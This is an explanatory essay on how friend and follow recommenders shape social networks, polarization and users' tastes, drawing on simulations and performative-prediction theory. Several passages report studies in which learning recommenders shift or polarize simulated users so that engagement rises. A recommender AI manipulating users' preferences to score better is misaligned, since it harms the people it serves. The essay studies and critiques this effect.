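Real networks rarely reach full agreement. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces one way of modelling this to Friedkin and Johnsen. People average their opinions with others' but also hold on to a fixed opinion of their own, so disagreement can last even in a connected network.

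Another remedy is bounded confidence, which means that people listen only to those whose views are close enough to theirs:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1/|Iᵢ|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over everyone in Iᵢ

The set Iᵢ contains person i and any contacts whose opinions are within ε of hers, and |Iᵢ| is the number of people in it. If ε is small, a network can settle into several camps that ignore each other, even when ties still connect them.

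### Six people and one suggestion

Suppose six people rate a plan to close their high street to cars, from 0 for terrible to 10 for excellent. Ana gives it 0, Ben 1, Chloe 2, Dev 8, Ella 9 and Finn 10. Their friendships form a chain in that order, so the only friendship between an opponent and a supporter is Chloe and Dev's.

In each round, everyone adopts the plain average of her own opinion and her friends' opinions. Chloe moves to (1 + 2 + 8)/3 = 3.7 and Dev to (2 + 8 + 9)/3 = 6.3. After many rounds, all six agree on 5.

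Now suppose that a recommender with no data on anyone's opinions suggests Ana to Chloe before the first round, because both are friends with Ben. Chloe accepts and, having time for only two friends, loses touch with Dev. Ana, Ben and Chloe settle on 1, and Dev, Ella and Finn settle on 9. The two sides are about as far apart as they were at the start, but without the suggestion their disagreement would have disappeared.

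The split depends on which tie Chloe drops. If she drops Ben, she is still linked to him through Ana, and everyone settles on about 4.9, compared with about 4.6 if she keeps all three friends.

The outcome also depends on how people respond to disagreement. The last row of the table below adds a rule that people's opinions move away from those of friends who differ from them by more than 3 points, which resembles the backfire effect that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans.

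| How people respond to their friends | Chloe keeps Dev | Chloe replaces Dev with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Average with all of them | Everyone at 5 | Two camps, at 1 and 9 |
| Average only with those within 3 points | Two camps, at 1 and 9 | Two camps, at 1 and 9 |
| Average with those within 3 points and move away from the rest | Two camps, at 0 and 10 | Two camps, at 1 and 9 |

The same suggestion creates a lasting division if people simply average the opinions of their contacts, has no effect on final opinions if people are influenced only by those with similar views (bounded confidence), and keeps people from becoming more extreme if they react against their opponents.

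Under bounded confidence, a moderate can influence people who would ignore an opponent. If Chloe and Dev stay friends and both befriend Gita, who rates the plan 5, each will listen to her because their ratings are just close enough to hers. All seven people then eventually agree on 5.

### Echo chambers that nobody chose

In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated a similar process on a larger scale. They varied how strongly suggestions depended on the number of shared contacts, and let opinions change along with the network. When suggestions strongly favoured people with many shared contacts, tight-knit communities formed and their opinions diverged, even when nobody in the model avoided disagreement.

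Under their opinion rule, opinions run from negative to positive, with 0 as neutral, and contacts pull a person towards their side of the debate. If Ana and all her friends mildly support the plan, averaging keeps her a mild supporter, but this rule can make her a stronger one. Close communities can therefore become more extreme than any of their members were at first.

Santos and colleagues also studied populations in which some people shift their opinions towards those of contacts from the other side and others shift away. In these populations, connecting people who shared few contacts moderated opinions. A recommender could suggest such connections without knowing anyone's politics, but real users may well decline them.

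### The starting network and the unfollowing rule

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) tested how much the starting network matters. They generated networks of 400 accounts and about 5,500 follows, divided into communities. They varied how many people held their community's typical opinion and how many follows stayed within communities.

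Opinions ranged from 0 to 1. In the bounded-confidence version, a user moved a fifth of the way towards the opinion of an account she interacted with if their opinions were less than 0.2 apart. A user at 0.50 would move to 0.52 after interacting with an account at 0.60, but would not move after interacting with one at 0.80. In another version, users exchanged evidence about a factual question, such as whether a new drug works better than an old one. The main findings were similar in both versions.

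The researchers compared four recommenders. One measured the overlap between two accounts' contacts, two used random walks (personalised PageRank and SALSA), and an idealised one suggested people with similar opinions. Each accepted suggestion replaced a random existing follow.

All four methods strengthened echo chambers when most people shared their community's opinion and many follows still crossed between communities. When opinions had little to do with communities, the methods had little effect and sometimes weakened echo chambers. In some networks that were already divided into communities, the random-walk methods weakened echo chambers by suggesting accounts from other communities.

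Cinus and colleagues measured echo chambers by the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they followed. They measured polarization by how rarely a random walk crossed between the two halves of the opinion scale. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and the figures are differences from a network without a recommender. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did for personalised PageRank under bounded confidence.

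| People assigned their community's opinion | Follows within communities | Echo chambers, random unfollowing | Echo chambers, unfollowing by disagreement | Polarization, random unfollowing | Polarization, unfollowing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | −0.03 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| 20% | 95% | −0.02 | +0.39 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| 80% | 5% | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

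In the columns on unfollowing by disagreement, users were more likely to drop an account the more they disagreed with it. This affected echo chambers far more than the suggestions did when unfollowing was random. In the third row, the increase was 0.08 with random unfollowing and 0.76 with unfollowing by disagreement.

The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the suggestions themselves. In the runs without a recommender, nobody followed or unfollowed anyone, so the differences in the table include the effect of the unfollowing that accepted suggestions triggered. Without a recommender, real users would still find new accounts and drop old ones.

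In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) used a fairer baseline. They simulated 100 people, each holding one of two opinions. At every step, one person either copied a random contact's opinion or replaced one of her ties with a tie to someone who agreed with her. In one version she could choose that new contact from the whole network, and in the other only from friends of friends.

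When people replaced ties often, free choice usually produced two large camps. Friend-of-friend choice broke the network into many small groups and left some people with no ties. In networks that began with many triangles, the most common group size was about 8 percent of the population. The model probably exaggerates this isolation, because a friend-of-friend method has nobody to suggest to a person without friends, while real services can suggest phone contacts or people with shared interests.

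### Combining shared contacts with shared opinions

*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, by Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, studies what happens when a recommender relies on both shared contacts and similar opinions. The chance that it suggests person j to person i is

P(i → j) = ρ × H(i, j) + (1 − ρ) × S(i, j)

where H depends on how similar their opinions are, S depends on how many contacts they share, and ρ is the weight on opinions. Apart from a little noise that gives everyone some chance,

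H(i, j) ∝ |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β)

S(i, j) ∝ (number of shared contacts)^η

The exponents β and η control how selective each part is. If one candidate shares four contacts with Ana and another shares two, S favours the first by a factor of 8 when η = 3, 2 when η = 1, and 1.3 when η = 0.4.

In each round, every person accepts one suggestion and drops a random old tie. Everybody's opinion then changes according to

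xᵢ(t + 1) = 0.99 xᵢ(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3 xⱼ(t)) over i's contacts)

The tanh function keeps each contact's influence between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of extremists. Without influence from contacts, opinions would move 1 percent closer to neutral each round.

With these settings, opinions stay between −10 and 10 in the long run, and a group that listens only to itself comes to agree on an extreme opinion, at about +9.95 or −9.95. If suggestions are random, the whole population drifts to one end of the scale, and either end is equally likely.

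Dantas Franco and colleagues use two measures. Polarization is the standard deviation of opinions, and radicalization is their average distance from 0. If 90 people are at +10 and ten are at −10, polarization is 6 and radicalization is 10. If the ten then move to +10, polarization falls to 0, but radicalization stays at 10.

The researchers first made the recommender's two parts, opinions and shared contacts, equally selective. Above a threshold of selectivity, polarization appeared regardless of the weight on opinions. When opinions had more weight, the threshold was an exponent of about 1, and the network split into two camps of similar size. When shared contacts had more weight, the threshold was higher, and very selective suggestions produced a large, tightly connected majority and many small opposing groups. People held strong views in both cases, but the standard deviation of opinions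 was lower in the second because the split was uneven.

They then made the opinion part very choosy, with β = 4, and varied the rest. If the part based on shared contacts was only weakly choosy, there were three outcomes:

- With a weight on opinions below 0.5, one side won and everyone joined it.
- With a weight between about 0.5 and 0.75, two groups of similar size stayed connected to each other, and radicalization was lowest.
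- With a higher weight, the groups drew apart and became more extreme.

### Why the mixture works differently

A simplified calculation with the same opinion rule helps explain this pattern. Suppose there are two equally large groups with opposite opinions, x and −x, and a fixed share f of everyone's ties crosses between them. The pull from the other side cancels part of the pull from a person's own side, so opinions settle where

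x = 10 × (1 − 2f) × tanh(0.3x)

| Ties that cross between the groups | Where opinions settle |
|---|---|
| None | About +9.95 and −9.95 |
| 10% | +7.9 and −7.9 |
| 20% | +5.6 and −5.6 |
| 25% | +4.3 and −4.3 |
| 30% | Everyone near +9.95, or everyone near −9.95 |

Ties between the groups moderate both sides up to about 27 percent. Beyond that, the balance becomes unstable. If one side is slightly stronger, it draws the other over to its side, and everyone then moves to the same extreme.

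A recommender that relies on similar opinions removes nearly all the ties between groups. So does one that relies strongly on shared contacts, because people with the most shared contacts tend to be in the same group. One that relies weakly on shared contacts keeps so many of these ties that one side's opinion takes over. A recommender that mixes the two criteria can keep an intermediate number, which allows moderate versions of both opinions to survive.

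The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Radicalization was lowest when η was below 0.4, where suggestions depend only loosely on shared contacts and are fairly close to random. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reaching people outside a user's group rather than from shared contacts themselves.

The supplementary results from Dantas Franco and colleagues are consistent with this. With β = 4 and a weight on opinions above 0.65, radicalization was lowest only when η was negative, so that the recommender preferred people with fewer shared contacts. With β = 1, radicalization had no clear minimum. The other main patterns held when the researchers increased the population from 100 to 300, and small changes in the noise made little difference.

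### How far the models fit real networks

The rule for how opinions change is probably the most important assumption. Under bounded confidence, where people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own, a tie between people at +8 and −8 might have no influence, so preserving such ties would not moderate anyone. Dantas Franco and colleagues suggest testing bounded confidence next. Starnini and colleagues conclude more generally that personalisation tends to increase polarisation in models, but that the outcome depends on how the algorithm interacts with the way people change their minds.

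Recommenders can appear to limit polarization when people give much more weight to opinions like their own. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations with this bias in which polarization rose less with every recommender tested than without one, apparently because the recommenders introduced people to more varied contacts than they would have chosen themselves.

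A recommender's effect also depends on how often users accept its suggestions. In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, simulated users accept every suggestion, but real partisans favour their own side. That preference can divide a network by itself, as it did with the cyclists and swimmers. If users turned down most suggestions to connect with the other side, a recommender would have to make many more of them to keep the same number of ties between groups.

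Most of the models also assume that each new tie replaces an old one, usually on the grounds that attention is limited. That is reasonable for the posts people read, but users seldom unfollow an old account when they follow a new one, and the old account may still appear in their feeds occasionally. In the example of the six friends, even a little remaining contact between Chloe and Dev would eventually bring everyone to the same opinion under plain averaging.

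The rounds in these models are hard to convert into real time. Dantas Franco and colleagues show opinions developing over 1,200 rounds, during which every user accepts 1,200 suggestions. At one accepted suggestion a week, that would take 23 years. A process that looks inevitable in a simulation could be too slow to matter, or other events could overwhelm it.

None of the main conclusions comes from a model fitted to records of both ties and opinions. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct quantitative comparison with real data, and Dantas Franco and colleagues used no dataset. Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet came closer in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (2021) by starting from real Twitter networks, where some recommenders increased polarization and others reduced it. But they still simulated users' opinions with DeGroot's averaging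 rule, so the study tests how recommenders would affect a realistic network if people changed their minds that way.

Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of simple rules. Veider and colleagues argue that this makes causes harder to isolate, because language models carry hidden biases from their training and don't reliably reproduce human decisions. A better test would use measured changes in attitudes, such as those in the experiment on X's feed, to set how strongly simulated people influence each other. Researchers could then check whether the simulation predicts the ties and opinions of people whose data they had not used.

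In these simulations, recommenders that match people by opinion also have access to each person's exact current opinion. A real platform has to infer opinions from what users click, follow and share.

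## What the system learns from users it has changed

When a platform infers what people like from their clicks and follows, it is partly measuring the effects of its own suggestions. If Ana befriends Chloe because of a suggestion and then opens more posts about climbing, the platform's next model will train on those clicks.

### How a suggested tie reaches the training data

The accepted suggestion becomes a training example, but the tie also affects later data indirectly, partly because the software uses Ana's contacts to infer her taste. After the new friendship, a graph neural network like VK's would represent Ana as a little more like Chloe. It may then rank other climbers higher for her, although she hasn't changed and may not even like climbing.

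Ana's taste can also change. Levy's experiment on Facebook showed that new subscriptions to news outlets can slightly shift people's feelings about political parties. Nobody has shown the same for friend suggestions, but if Chloe gets Ana interested in climbing, the next model will learn from Ana's changed preferences.

Finally, suggestions can affect who uses the service. If they help climbers find friends but leave chess players with nobody to talk to, more chess players will quit, and next year's data will contain a larger share of climbers. The evidence is mixed. Suggestions seemed to keep new users on one workplace network, but varying them on Twitter made no detectable difference.

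Clicks alone do not show why a user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A system that records only clicks will have the same data on both, although Alice is more likely to read an article about federal politics. Friend suggestions probably make cases like Bob's more common, because they give people more friends whose photographs might lead them to click.

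### A model that improves without learning

An invented example shows how such changes can flatter a model. Suppose interest in climbing runs from 0 to 1. Ana's interest is 0.50, and the accounts she follows average 0.80, largely because of past suggestions. In each round, her taste moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards theirs. After t rounds, it is

0.80 − 0.30 × 0.8ᵗ

A crude model always predicts 0.80, on the assumption that Ana likes whatever her contacts like. Another always predicts 0.50, which is correct at the start.

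| Round | Ana's taste | Error when predicting 0.80 | Error when predicting 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

After four rounds, the crude model's error has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12, even though the model hasn't learned anything. A company that compared the two models at that point would keep the crude one and discard the other, even though only the discarded model had been right about Ana.

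Users' average interest can rise and a model's average error can fall even when nobody's taste changes. Suppose a service has 100 users with an interest of 0.20 and 100 with an interest of 0.80. The average is 0.50, and a model that always predicts 0.80 has an average error of 0.30. If 75 of the less interested users leave, the average interest of the remaining 125 is 0.68, and the model's average error is 0.12.

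To tell these cases apart, the company would have to track individual users, including those who left. Real users' tastes probably change much more slowly than in this example, judging by the small shifts in Levy's experiment.

### Stable predictions and optimal ones

The theory of performative prediction deals with models that change the data they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses D(θ) for the data that people produce once a company uses a model with settings θ, and Risk(θ, D) for that model's average error on data D. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, the data depends on which model the company chooses, so a model can be good in two senses.

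A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would not change it:

θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable)) over all θ

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error on the data that this other model would itself produce:

θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

Suppose a company predicts the chance θ that Ana will open a climbing post. The higher the prediction, the more climbers the company suggests to her, and the more she comes to like climbing. Her actual chance of opening a climbing post becomes 0.3 + 0.5θ.

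If the company first predicts 0.30, Ana's chance of opening a post becomes 0.45. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.45, which raises her chance to 0.525, and so on. The prediction settles at 0.60, where it equals her chance. The average squared error there is 0.24, because Ana opens some posts and ignores others, and the model cannot predict which.

If the company always predicts 1, Ana's chance rises to 0.80. The prediction is too high, but the average squared error still falls to 0.20 because Ana has become more predictable. In this example, always predicting 1 is performatively optimal.

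Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the terms "learning" and "steering" for the two ways to reduce error. If Ana's chance had stayed at 0.60, a prediction of 1 would have had an error of 0.40, so the model is a worse description of Ana as she was. Steering her from 0.60 to 0.80 halved that error. "Optimal" therefore refers only to the company's error, not to whether the change is good for Ana.

Ordinary retraining would not keep the optimal prediction. After a round at 1, the data would show that Ana opens 80 percent of the posts, so the next prediction would be 0.80, then 0.70, then 0.65, and eventually 0.60 again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues that explains when this happens. Retraining approaches a single stable model if

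ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends around its minimum, and β measures how much a change in the data shifts the slope of that curve. In the example, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the distance from 0.60 halves in each round. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks like VK's, because their error can have many separate low points. Retraining such a model may never settle.

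Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. A company at the stable point of 0.60 would see its predictions confirmed every month, even though it had changed Ana's tastes. Without any climbers among her suggestions, her chance would have been 0.30.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies predictions that shape outcomes and still come true. It assumes that predictions change outcomes but not the information used to make them. For example, a forecast of heart disease may lead to treatment that prevents the disease, but it can't change how long the patient has smoked. Friend suggestions change both, because an accepted suggestion adds a tie to the social graph that the model uses for its next prediction.

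Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that becomes congested because an app tells many drivers it is the fastest. A recommender might correctly predict that a well-known engineer answers most requests, suggest her to thousands of people, and leave her with too many requests to answer.

### Predicting ties in a changing network

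Two recent papers apply these ideas to social ties. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that repeatedly receives a pair of people and must predict whether they will connect. The network changes after every prediction, and the prediction may have caused the change.

Their algorithm's predictions match how often people actually connect, within many groups at once. For example, among pairs of an engineer and a nurse to whom it gives a 20 percent chance, about 20 percent should connect. The same should be true of pairs with exactly three mutual contacts. The researchers prove that the total error on such tests grows no faster than the square root of the number of predictions, so quadrupling the number of predictions halves the guaranteed limit on the average error. The proof applies however people respond to the predictions.

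However, the guarantee concerns stability rather than optimality, because it compares the algorithm with alternatives only on the network that the algorithm itself produced. Suppose the algorithm suggested only climbers to Ana, and she now has 30 friends who climb. An alternative would have introduced her to chess players, but the comparison measures only how well it would have predicted the friendships she did make, not the value of those she might have made.

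Dwork and colleagues also discuss using suggestions to steer a network towards a goal, such as more ties between groups. Their method works one decision at a time, so it might suggest the tie that increases mixing most today, even if another would increase it more over the next year. They leave long-range planning to future work.

Separating the ties a recommender causes from those that would have formed anyway requires some randomness in what it shows. *COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026) defines the effect of a suggestion as the difference between the chance that two people connect if the platform shows it and the chance if it does not. Suppose 12 percent of engineers connect with a given type of candidate when the platform suggests them and 8 percent do when it does not, while for nurses the figures are 9 and 1 percent. Engineers connect more often after a suggestion, but suggestions raise the rate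 by 8 percentage points for nurses and only 4 for engineers.

COPF is a layer of software that adjusts an existing recommender to keep such effects similar across groups. It shows some candidates at random and records the probability of showing each one. It then combines a model's guess with the observed response:

estimate = guess + (response − guess) / probability of showing the candidate

The second term applies only if the platform showed the candidate. Suppose the model predicts a 10 percent chance of acceptance, the true chance is 15 percent, and the platform shows the candidate at random a fifth of the time. The estimate is 4.6 if the user accepts, −0.4 if she declines, and 0.1 if she never sees the suggestion. A single estimate is useless alone, but over many cases the estimates average 0.15, the true chance, because the random suggestions correct the model's error.

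Li and Zou tested COPF on records of Wikipedia edits and product reviews, and on artificial data with a built-in bias between two groups. On the artificial data, adding COPF to one model reduced the worst gap between groups, averaged over three runs, from 4.8 to 2.7 percentage points in the period after a change in the recommender. The correct item also appeared in the top ten 42 percent of the time, up from 30 percent. Results were mixed on the Wikipedia data, and COPF made almost no difference on the reviews.

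None of these datasets contains friendships. The groups in the Wikipedia and review data were also arbitrary, because Li and Zou mainly divided accounts by whether their ID number was odd or even. In the tests, a link could form only if the system had shown it, but in real life Ana could also have met Chloe at Ben's birthday party. COPF estimates whether a suggestion leads to a tie, but not whether the tie then changes anyone's taste.

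### Separating choice from feedback

Perez, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution*, try to separate people's own tendency to choose similar contacts from the reinforcement that comes from earlier interactions and algorithms. In simplified form, their model gives the rate of new interactions between two groups as

rate at time t = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − s)), summed over earlier interactions at times s

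The baseline μ represents people's lasting tendencies. Each earlier interaction makes further ones more likely by α, which can depend on a link predictor's scores. This effect fades at rate β.

Perez and colleagues distinguish the share of all past interactions that stayed within groups from the share at current rates. Suppose 600 of a network's first 1,000 interactions were within groups. A new recommender then raises the rate to 80 percent, and 250 more interactions follow. The overall share rises only from 60 to 64 percent (800 out of 1,250), while Perez and colleagues' measure would show 80 percent. In their simulations, this measure changed immediately when the rules changed, while the cumulative share lagged far behind.

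The model can separate reinforcement from preference only if users' baseline preferences stay constant. If suggestions gradually made people prefer their own group, the model would count some of that change as reinforcement. It could help a company notice that its recommender is increasing segregation, but it could not show whether users now want that segregation.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) simulates a feedback loop in which recommendations change users' ties and the model then trains on the new network. The network's structure depended more on when the recommender was introduced than on which algorithm it used. A recommender introduced at round 25 tended to preserve the ties users had already formed between clusters. The users were artificial, but the paper suggests that a real service could test the result by randomly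 varying when new communities first receive recommendations and comparing the communities after 30 days.

### Side effects and incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learning system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a crash-prediction model's warnings help drivers avoid crashes. If the same model is trained in summer and then used in snow, its inputs also change, but the model did not cause that change.

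A system can cause such a shift even when the shift doesn't improve its training score. VK's model, for example, is scored in training only on responses that the company has already recorded, so a change in Ana's taste next year cannot reduce the model's error on a suggestion she answered last week. If the suggestion changes her taste, that is a side effect. A system has an incentive to change users when doing so would improve its score, as it might if the company rewarded it for Ana's activity over the following year.

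Side effects can still be large. In a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a person's taste moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. They represent tastes and items as arrows of length 1, and her rating of an item is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After each recommendation, her taste p moves in the direction of

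p + η × (rating of item q) × q

where η sets the speed, and the model then rescales the arrow to length 1. If her first rating is 0.10 and η is 0.2, recommending the same item ten times raises the rating to 0.53, and twenty times raises it to 0.97. High ratings are therefore almost trivial to achieve, because the recommender only has to find something the user likes slightly and keep showing it.

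Accepting one follow suggestion can produce this kind of repetition, since it may bring hundreds of posts by the same person. But Dean and Morgenstern's equation leaves out boredom, which they note would have the opposite effect. Ana may well tire of Chloe's photographs of rock faces long before she sees the twentieth.

### Incentives that designers did not intend

Krueger and colleagues show that a system can act on an incentive to change its surroundings even when its designers reward only immediate results. In their simplest test, a program plays each round of a game against its own previous move.

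| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

In any round, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating. But a program that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Programs trained only on the current round's reward should defect, and with a standard method they almost always did.

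Population-based training changed the results. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, so they scored higher and were copied more often. Many of the resulting programs cooperated, although none was rewarded for planning ahead. Q-learning, another method, also produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

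The researchers then simulated a news recommender. At each step, a user of some type arrived, the system chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. The user's interest in the top article's topic always rose. Users of her type also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much that type liked the article, so the mix of users changed along with their tastes.

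Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it made users' interests drift faster and further. The user base changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps it usually consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and reduced them among less accurate ones.

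The researchers had built drift into the simulation, so some was certain to occur. They found that changing the training method can increase it, even when the measure of success stays the same. They tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

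Companies may do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a people recommender on different users and keep the most successful. If a test lasts for months and measures retention, a version can win because it has changed its users in ways that keep them on the service, even if each version learned only to predict clicks. LinkedIn's test of profile suggestions measured subscriber retention as well as clicks. Nothing suggests that the new model won by changing what subscribers wanted, but the test could not have ruled this out.

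### Systems rewarded for the long term

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise reward, often over a long series of decisions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used it to train a recommender for total engagement over time, then compared that recommender with one trained for immediate engagement. Their simulated users started with similar preferences but could drift towards preferences that made their choices more predictable and allowed higher engagement.

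| How the researchers valued the items users chose | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The recommender trained for immediate engagement pushed users in the same direction but less strongly.

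Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term system's incentive to manipulate users would lead it to do so. The experiment is good evidence that such systems can learn to manipulate users, but it doesn't show how often they would have the opportunity with real users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender of political content, trained with Q-learning, that consistently learned to polarize users early on. Its later recommendations succeeded more reliably because they matched the users' new views. According to Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, this strategy depends on a backfire effect. Bail and colleagues found a similar effect among Republicans, but Levy's experiment did not reproduce it. If most people do not react this way, the recommender would need a different strategy.

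In a master's thesis, Sparr rewards simulated recommenders directly for making users more or less polarized. The thesis explores what a company or government might do deliberately, and Sparr states that it does not show that anyone is doing this or that it is even possible with current methods.

All of these simulations recommend content, not people. A people recommender with a long-term reward might favour contacts who post every day, or who make a user's behaviour easier to predict. Its influence on the user would also depend on what those contacts do, which could make planning harder. Nobody appears to have tested this.

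There is also no public evidence that any deployed people recommender uses long-term rewards to choose whom to suggest. Carroll and colleagues list YouTube and Meta among the companies that have done notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, and Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun to integrate such systems, but neither paper mentions friend suggestions. The published accounts of VK's friend recommender and LinkedIn's profile suggestions describe models that learn from acceptances and clicks. Companies don't publish everything, so some may use long-term rewards, but the known systems change users mainly as a side effect.

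### Feeds that reach beyond a user's ties

The feedback loop between whom people follow and what they like weakens if they see fewer posts from the accounts they follow. Many feeds now include posts from strangers. In November 2026, LinkedIn described a model called Profile Relevance that selects posts by people a member does not follow. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* that a language model summarizes each member's profile and posting history. The system then judges how well posts match that summary on points such as topic, job title, industry and location.

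Profile Relevance is part of a longer change. LinkedIn engineers report in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) that the feed already had separate systems for finding posts by unconnected members. VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model* lists the older sources, which included a chronological index of posts from the member's network and another of topics trending nearby. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) reports that the company described the rebuilt system in March 2026, when the platform had more than 1.3 billion members.

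Ana's example gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose some of the posts Ana sees come from accounts she follows, which still average 0.80, and the rest come from strangers and match her current taste exactly. Then only the followed accounts pull her towards 0.80.

| Share of posts from followed accounts | Ana's taste after four rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
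| 0% | 0.50 |

LinkedIn probably still ranks near the top of this table, because its engineers reported in 2026 that connections and follows supplied over 70 percent of the feed. A service that relied mostly on strangers' posts would rank lower.

But ties can also influence which strangers' posts people see. Meta uses the social graph to recommend videos, so if Ana's friends climb, she may see climbing videos by people she has never heard of. In the example, those posts might also average 0.80, and her taste would then move as fast as if she followed everyone in her feed. LinkedIn's model appears less subject to this effect because it relies on what members write about themselves and what they post, although new contacts may eventually change what they write and post.

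Strangers' posts can also lead to new ties, as they did in the experiment on X's feed. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates the effects of recommended ties and recommended posts separately. One version adds recommended ties before users start to interact, while the other keeps the network fixed and shows users strangers' posts at every step. This makes the two effects easier to compare, but neither version lets a user follow a stranger whose post she liked.

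Some services are also letting users return to feeds drawn from their own networks. In September 2026, LinkedIn was testing an alternative feed made up entirely of follows and connections, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *LinkedIn tests Network tab to encourage engagement among connections*. Every post in this feed will come from or through a tie, including ties that People You May Know suggested years ago.

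## Which changes to the network should a system make?

When suggestions help form people's preferences, their later satisfaction is not enough by itself to tell which suggestion was better. Suppose Ana has spent a year climbing with Chloe and says she is glad the software introduced them. If the software had suggested a chess player instead, she might have spent the year at a chess club and been just as glad.

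In the invented table below, four versions of Ana rate three possible networks from 0 to 10.

| Who is judging | Climbing friends | Chess friends | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Ana after a year among climbers | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Ana after a year among chess players | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Ana after a year without suggestions | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Ana will eventually rate her network a 9 whichever friends she gets. Today she would choose the chess players. Without suggestions, she would drift towards climbing because her colleague Ben climbs, and in a year she would choose the climbers.

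A company cannot avoid the choice by removing its suggestions, because that shapes the network too. Ana would still meet people through Ben, and the company would still decide whose posts she sees. A network without suggestions isn't necessarily better. Su and colleagues noted that without a recommender, Twitter's users might have turned to lists that favoured popular accounts even more. Switching off an old recommender also doesn't restore the network that would have existed without it. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, some effects persisted after the suggestions stopped.

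### Staying close to the change that would happen anyway

In a 2022 study of simulated users, Carroll and colleagues proposed a cautious standard under which people's tastes may change, but the system should not push them far from where they were heading. They define "safe shifts" as changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and they treat larger departures from these as a reason to investigate.

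Ideally, they would compare a user with the person she would have become if she could see everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can observe that person, so they use a recommender that shows items at random. The distance between the two paths is

distance = Σ (value of each chosen item to the user as she became − its value to the user as she would have been)

The Ana whom the climbers helped to create gives them a score of 9, and the Ana who had no suggestions gives them a 6, a distance of 3. For the chess players, the scores are 9 and 4, a distance of 5. By this standard, the chess players are therefore more concerning, even though Ana today prefers them to the climbers.

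Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find this reasoning promising but object to the random baseline. That baseline is especially unsuitable for people recommenders, because a random account on a large service is almost certain to be a stranger whom Ana would ignore. Making random suggestions would therefore have practically the same effect as making none. Random friends of friends would be more plausible suggestions, but they would also change the network by closing triangles.

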